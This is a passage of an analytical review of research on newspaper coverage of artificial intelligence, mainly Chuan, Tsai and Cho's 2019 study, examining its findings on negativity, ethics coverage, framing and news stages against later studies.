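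However, of 1,000 articles in the same newspapers that were not mainly about AI, 40.8% were negative. North American newspapers were also more negative than those in China, India and the Middle East in both kinds of article. Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution in North American AI coverage reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

Piper and Pearman's filter had rejected the comparison articles, yet the models were still asked how each one portrayed AI. With little or nothing about AI to assess, the models may have rated the article's general tone instead. The 40.8% would then be a reasonable measure of ordinary news, but not quite the same measure as the 33.1%.

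Even so, if newspapers ordinarily write more about problems than benefits, a near tie in the 2019 figures would mean that they treated AI rather gently. Chuan and colleagues coded only articles that mentioned AI, so their data cannot show whether newspapers treated it more gently than other subjects.

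## How much attention ethics received, and how deep it went

Ethics was the dominant topic of 25 of the 399 articles (6.3%), making it the fifth most common topic. In the master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) found a similarly minor role for ethics in 64 stories from CNN and three of the same newspapers. Eight of the stories (12.5%) framed AI in terms of morality or ethics.

The share of articles that discussed ethics at all rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018, which works out to 10 of 123 articles and then 38 of 142. Chuan and colleagues did not test the difference, but a standard comparison of two percentages gives p ≈ 0.0001, with a 95% confidence interval for the rise of about 10 to 27 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain the rise.

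The coders could still have become quicker to notice ethics as they worked, but a separate study suggests that the growth was real. For *AI in the headlines* (2020), Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević collected 254 English-language articles about the ethics of AI. Their search covered 2013 to October 2018. They found nothing suitable from 2013, and 129 of the articles (51%) came from 2018. In Chuan, Tsai and Cho's sample, only 39% of the articles from 2014 onwards came from 2018. The two studies used different publications, but writing about AI ethics seems to have been growing faster than writing about AI in general.

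Much of this growth came from articles mainly about other topics. Only 25 articles in the whole sample were mainly about ethics, so at least 23 of the 48 that discussed ethics in 2017 and 2018 had a different main topic.

Later authors have cited the study as evidence of both the neglect of ethics and its rise. Piper and Pearman list it among early work showing that coverage focused far more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of AI headlines in ten European and American newspapers, cites its finding that ethics "dramatically increased" from 2017 to 2018. Both readings have support, since ethics more than tripled its share in a year but was still the main topic of few articles. There is less support for the neglect of governance, since politics and policy was the third most common main topic and 37.3% of the 2018 articles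 discussed it.

### Whether the coverage was shallow

Chuan and colleagues looked more closely at the articles mainly about ethics. They write that most articles raised general questions about matters such as privacy and misuse in the title, introduction or final paragraph, but did not examine a particular ethical issue in depth. They make this claim only in the paper's conclusion.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho give no count, and it isn't clear which articles "most" refers to. If they meant the 25 articles mainly about ethics, 13 would be a majority. The only article they describe is about using AI to fight unethical wildlife trade, and they mention it to show that ethics coverage could be positive, not that it was shallow.

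The paper gives misuse and privacy as examples of concerns that articles raised only in general terms. This is hard to reconcile with its specificity ratings, which place misuse, privacy and ethical problems among the five risks that newspapers discussed most concretely.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing different articles. An article has ethics as a topic if it discusses ethics as a subject, while "ethical concerns" is a type of risk that an article on any topic can mention. A business report might describe one company's misuse of customer data in detail, which would raise the rating for misuse. An opinion piece about AI ethics might ask only who should be responsible when machines make mistakes, and so seem shallow on a close reading. Still, it would be odd if articles mainly about ethics were generally vaguer about ethical risks than other articles.

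A high ranking also does not show that newspapers discussed a risk thoroughly, because misuse could outrank job loss and still have a low average on a three-point scale.

Coverage can also be concrete without being deep. A journalist can report how many people lost their data, and to whom, without considering what the company owed them or how to weigh privacy against a useful service. Both findings could therefore be true. But Chuan and colleagues complain of a lack of "specific discussions", which sounds like the quality that the coders rated. The depth claim is best read as the impression of researchers who knew the articles well. It could easily be right, but it isn't as well supported as the counts.

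Ouchchy and colleagues provide better evidence, because they recorded what articles about AI ethics contained. They found that 99% named an ethical issue and 82% made some recommendation, but only 11% drew on an ethical theory or set of principles, most often utilitarianism, Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or the Hippocratic Oath. A third discussed AI without mentioning a particular technology.

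The recommendations often had little to do with the problems. Prejudice in AI systems was the most common issue, with 57 mentions, but recommendations to control or study bias came up only three times. The most common recommendations were to develop ethical guidelines and to hold a public debate. Ouchchy and colleagues conclude that the discussion was "sophisticated in tone" but "not yet in content".

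Chuan, Tsai and Cho also infer that the writers knew too little about AI or ethics. Their data can't show this, since a knowledgeable journalist limited to 600 words might also leave out utilitarianism. Naming an ethical theory is a crude test of an article's depth, because an article can examine fairness carefully without mentioning one. One text they quote came from Business Wire, which distributes press releases, so not all the texts were ordinary journalism.

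Ouchchy and colleagues quote the 2019 paper on the growth and shallowness of ethics coverage, but blame its "lack of focus on ethics" and its sampling for how little detail it gives on particular issues. The first criticism is fair, because a general sample of AI articles produced only 25 that were mainly about ethics, about a tenth as many as Ouchchy and colleagues had. But a general sample is the right way to find out what share of AI news concerns ethics, which cannot be measured from a collection made up entirely of ethics articles.

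### Single events and society at large

Most articles (61.2%) were episodic, meaning they focused on a single event or example. Another 26.8% were thematic, and 12.0% mixed the two. Nearly half (48.1%) framed AI's effects as societal, 25.3% framed them as personal, and 26.6% combined both framings.

Both choices varied with the topic. Business articles were more likely than others to be episodic and personal, as one would expect of reports on product launches and company founders. Articles about threats or politics were more often thematic and societal. Science fiction and entertainment leaned towards personal framing, while technology and education leaned towards the mixed category. These relationships were moderate, each with a Cramér's V of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

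Ethics articles leaned towards societal framing, but Chuan and colleagues do not report a lean towards thematic framing. There could still have been one, because the sample included only 25 ethics articles. About seven of them would be thematic if ethics were no different from other topics, and the number would have to reach about 12 for the difference to be statistically significant.

An episodic article, such as an investigation of one biased hiring program, can be very thorough, and a thematic article can consist entirely of generalities. The high episodic share is therefore not further evidence of shallow coverage.

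### Was AI at an early stage as a news story?

Chuan and colleagues used these results to judge how far coverage of AI had developed, citing a model in which news about an emerging issue passes through initial, scientific, human and political stages. They took the prominence of science and technology, together with episodic framing, as signs that coverage was still at an early stage. They also took societal framing and the growth of political coverage as signs that it had begun to move into the human and political stages.

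The model comes from *AIDS in the 1980s*, in which Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) counted 6,694 stories about AIDS in three American newspapers and on three television networks. They plotted the stories by month and used a Chow test, which checks whether a series changes at a given date. The test supported three breaks, which divide the coverage into four eras.

| Era | Dates | Stories per month | What began it |
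|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | June 1981 to April 1983 | 4 | First reports of the disease |
| Science | May 1983 to June 1985 | 24 | A medical journal's suggestion that household contact might spread AIDS |
| Human | July 1985 to January 1987 | 112 | The illness of the actor Rock Hudson, then a dispute over whether Ryan White, a boy with AIDS, could attend school |
| Political | February 1987 to December 1988 | 168 | Proposals for mandatory testing, and the privacy disputes that followed |

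The 2019 results don't fit this model well. Business was the leading topic of AI coverage, but the model has no business stage. Rogers and colleagues called their third era "human" because Hudson and White personalized the epidemic. A similar era in AI coverage would show personal framing, but Chuan and colleagues point to societal framing, which is closer to the opposite.

A more basic problem is that identifying a stage requires evidence of change over time, but Chuan and colleagues report the episodic and societal shares only for the whole period. An overall episodic share of 61.2% could mean that the share stayed constant or that it fell from 90% to 50%. Most of the articles date from 2016 to 2018, so the overall figures cannot show what the shares were before then.

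The yearly figures for politics are more useful. Politics and policy appeared in 22.4% of articles in 2016 (15 of 67) and 37.3% in 2018 (53 of 142). The increase is probably real (p ≈ 0.03), but it does not show which stage AI coverage had reached. In the AIDS coverage, the share of stories about government policy stayed at roughly 30% from early 1983 onwards, through the science, human and political eras. The political era stood out because policy stories now outnumbered medical research stories by almost two to one.

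The yearly counts are enough to show, without the model, that AI was becoming a more political subject by 2018. Rogers and colleagues were explaining how one issue stayed in the news for years, and their data don't imply that a commercial technology would follow the same sequence.

### The case for deeper coverage

Chuan and colleagues conclude that newspapers need to discuss AI's risks and benefits in more depth and more concretely, so that people can critically assess how others use and misuse AI. Their reasons are that news media influence people's attitudes to an emerging technology and that most articles treat ethics only in general terms.

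The first premise is stronger than the paper's earlier statement that coverage "may influence" attitudes. The inconsistency matters little, because better coverage would be worth having even if it only might affect readers. The second premise is the claim about how deeply articles discussed ethics, which the paper didn't back with counts. Ouchchy and colleagues provide some support for it.

The argument also relies on an unstated premise that deeper articles make readers better judges of AI. This doesn't follow from the claim that news influences attitudes, because a long, detailed and one-sided article might influence readers a great deal and leave them worse informed.

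Experiments on framing mostly test the first premise. Obozintsev edited a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions into four versions, which presented its benefits, its dangers, both, or neither. Each of 176 students received one version at random and answered questions about their feelings and opinions. Neither the benefits nor the dangers had a significant effect alone. The only significant result was that the combination of the two made students more hopeful and enthusiastic (p = 0.03).

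That result may well be a fluke. Obozintsev measured 12 outcomes and tested three effects on each, and 36 tests would produce one or two significant results on average even if the articles had no effect. The lack of other effects is also weak evidence, because the sample was small, the article was fairly mild, and Obozintsev did not check that the students had read it. Longer and more one-sided articles, shown to much larger samples, can shift opinion about AI.

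Experiments like these compare articles that favour AI with articles that warn against it. To test the unstated premise, researchers would have to give some readers a passing mention of an ethical problem and others a full discussion of it, and measure how well each group could evaluate a new case. Obozintsev's two-sided version was the fullest of the four, but readers feeling more hopeful after reading it doesn't show that they judged AI more critically.

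### Ethics in later coverage

In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) analyzed the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal and found that the newspapers discussed societal and economic effects most often. Unlike the 2019 study, they also coded whom the newspapers held responsible for causing and solving ethical problems, and found that it was society more often than individuals. This finding doesn't show how deep the coverage was, because a journalist who holds society responsible may call for a particular law or write only that society must adapt.

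Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o to find and classify harms from AI in online news published between January 2022 and October 2024. They identified 12,385 articles from six countries that reported at least one harm, including 7,893 from the United States. An article could report several kinds of harm.

| Type of risk | Share of the US articles |
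|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

This scheme has no category for ethics in general. A problem that the 2019 coders might have recorded as an "ethical concern" would have to be classified as a particular harm, such as discrimination. Across the six countries, privacy and security was the second least common of the seven types of risk, although privacy was one of the three most common risks in the 2019 study. Newspapers may have lost interest in privacy, or other risks may have displaced it after ChatGPT. The difference may also come from the samples, since Allaham and colleagues used only freely accessible articles, whereas most of the 2019 sample came from the New York Times.

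They found that a single type of risk could include opposite complaints. Among articles that reported a harm, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of those from right-leaning US outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Some right-leaning outlets warned that chatbots trained on Wikipedia might be biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. The 2019 scheme would probably have classified both as bias built into the technology.
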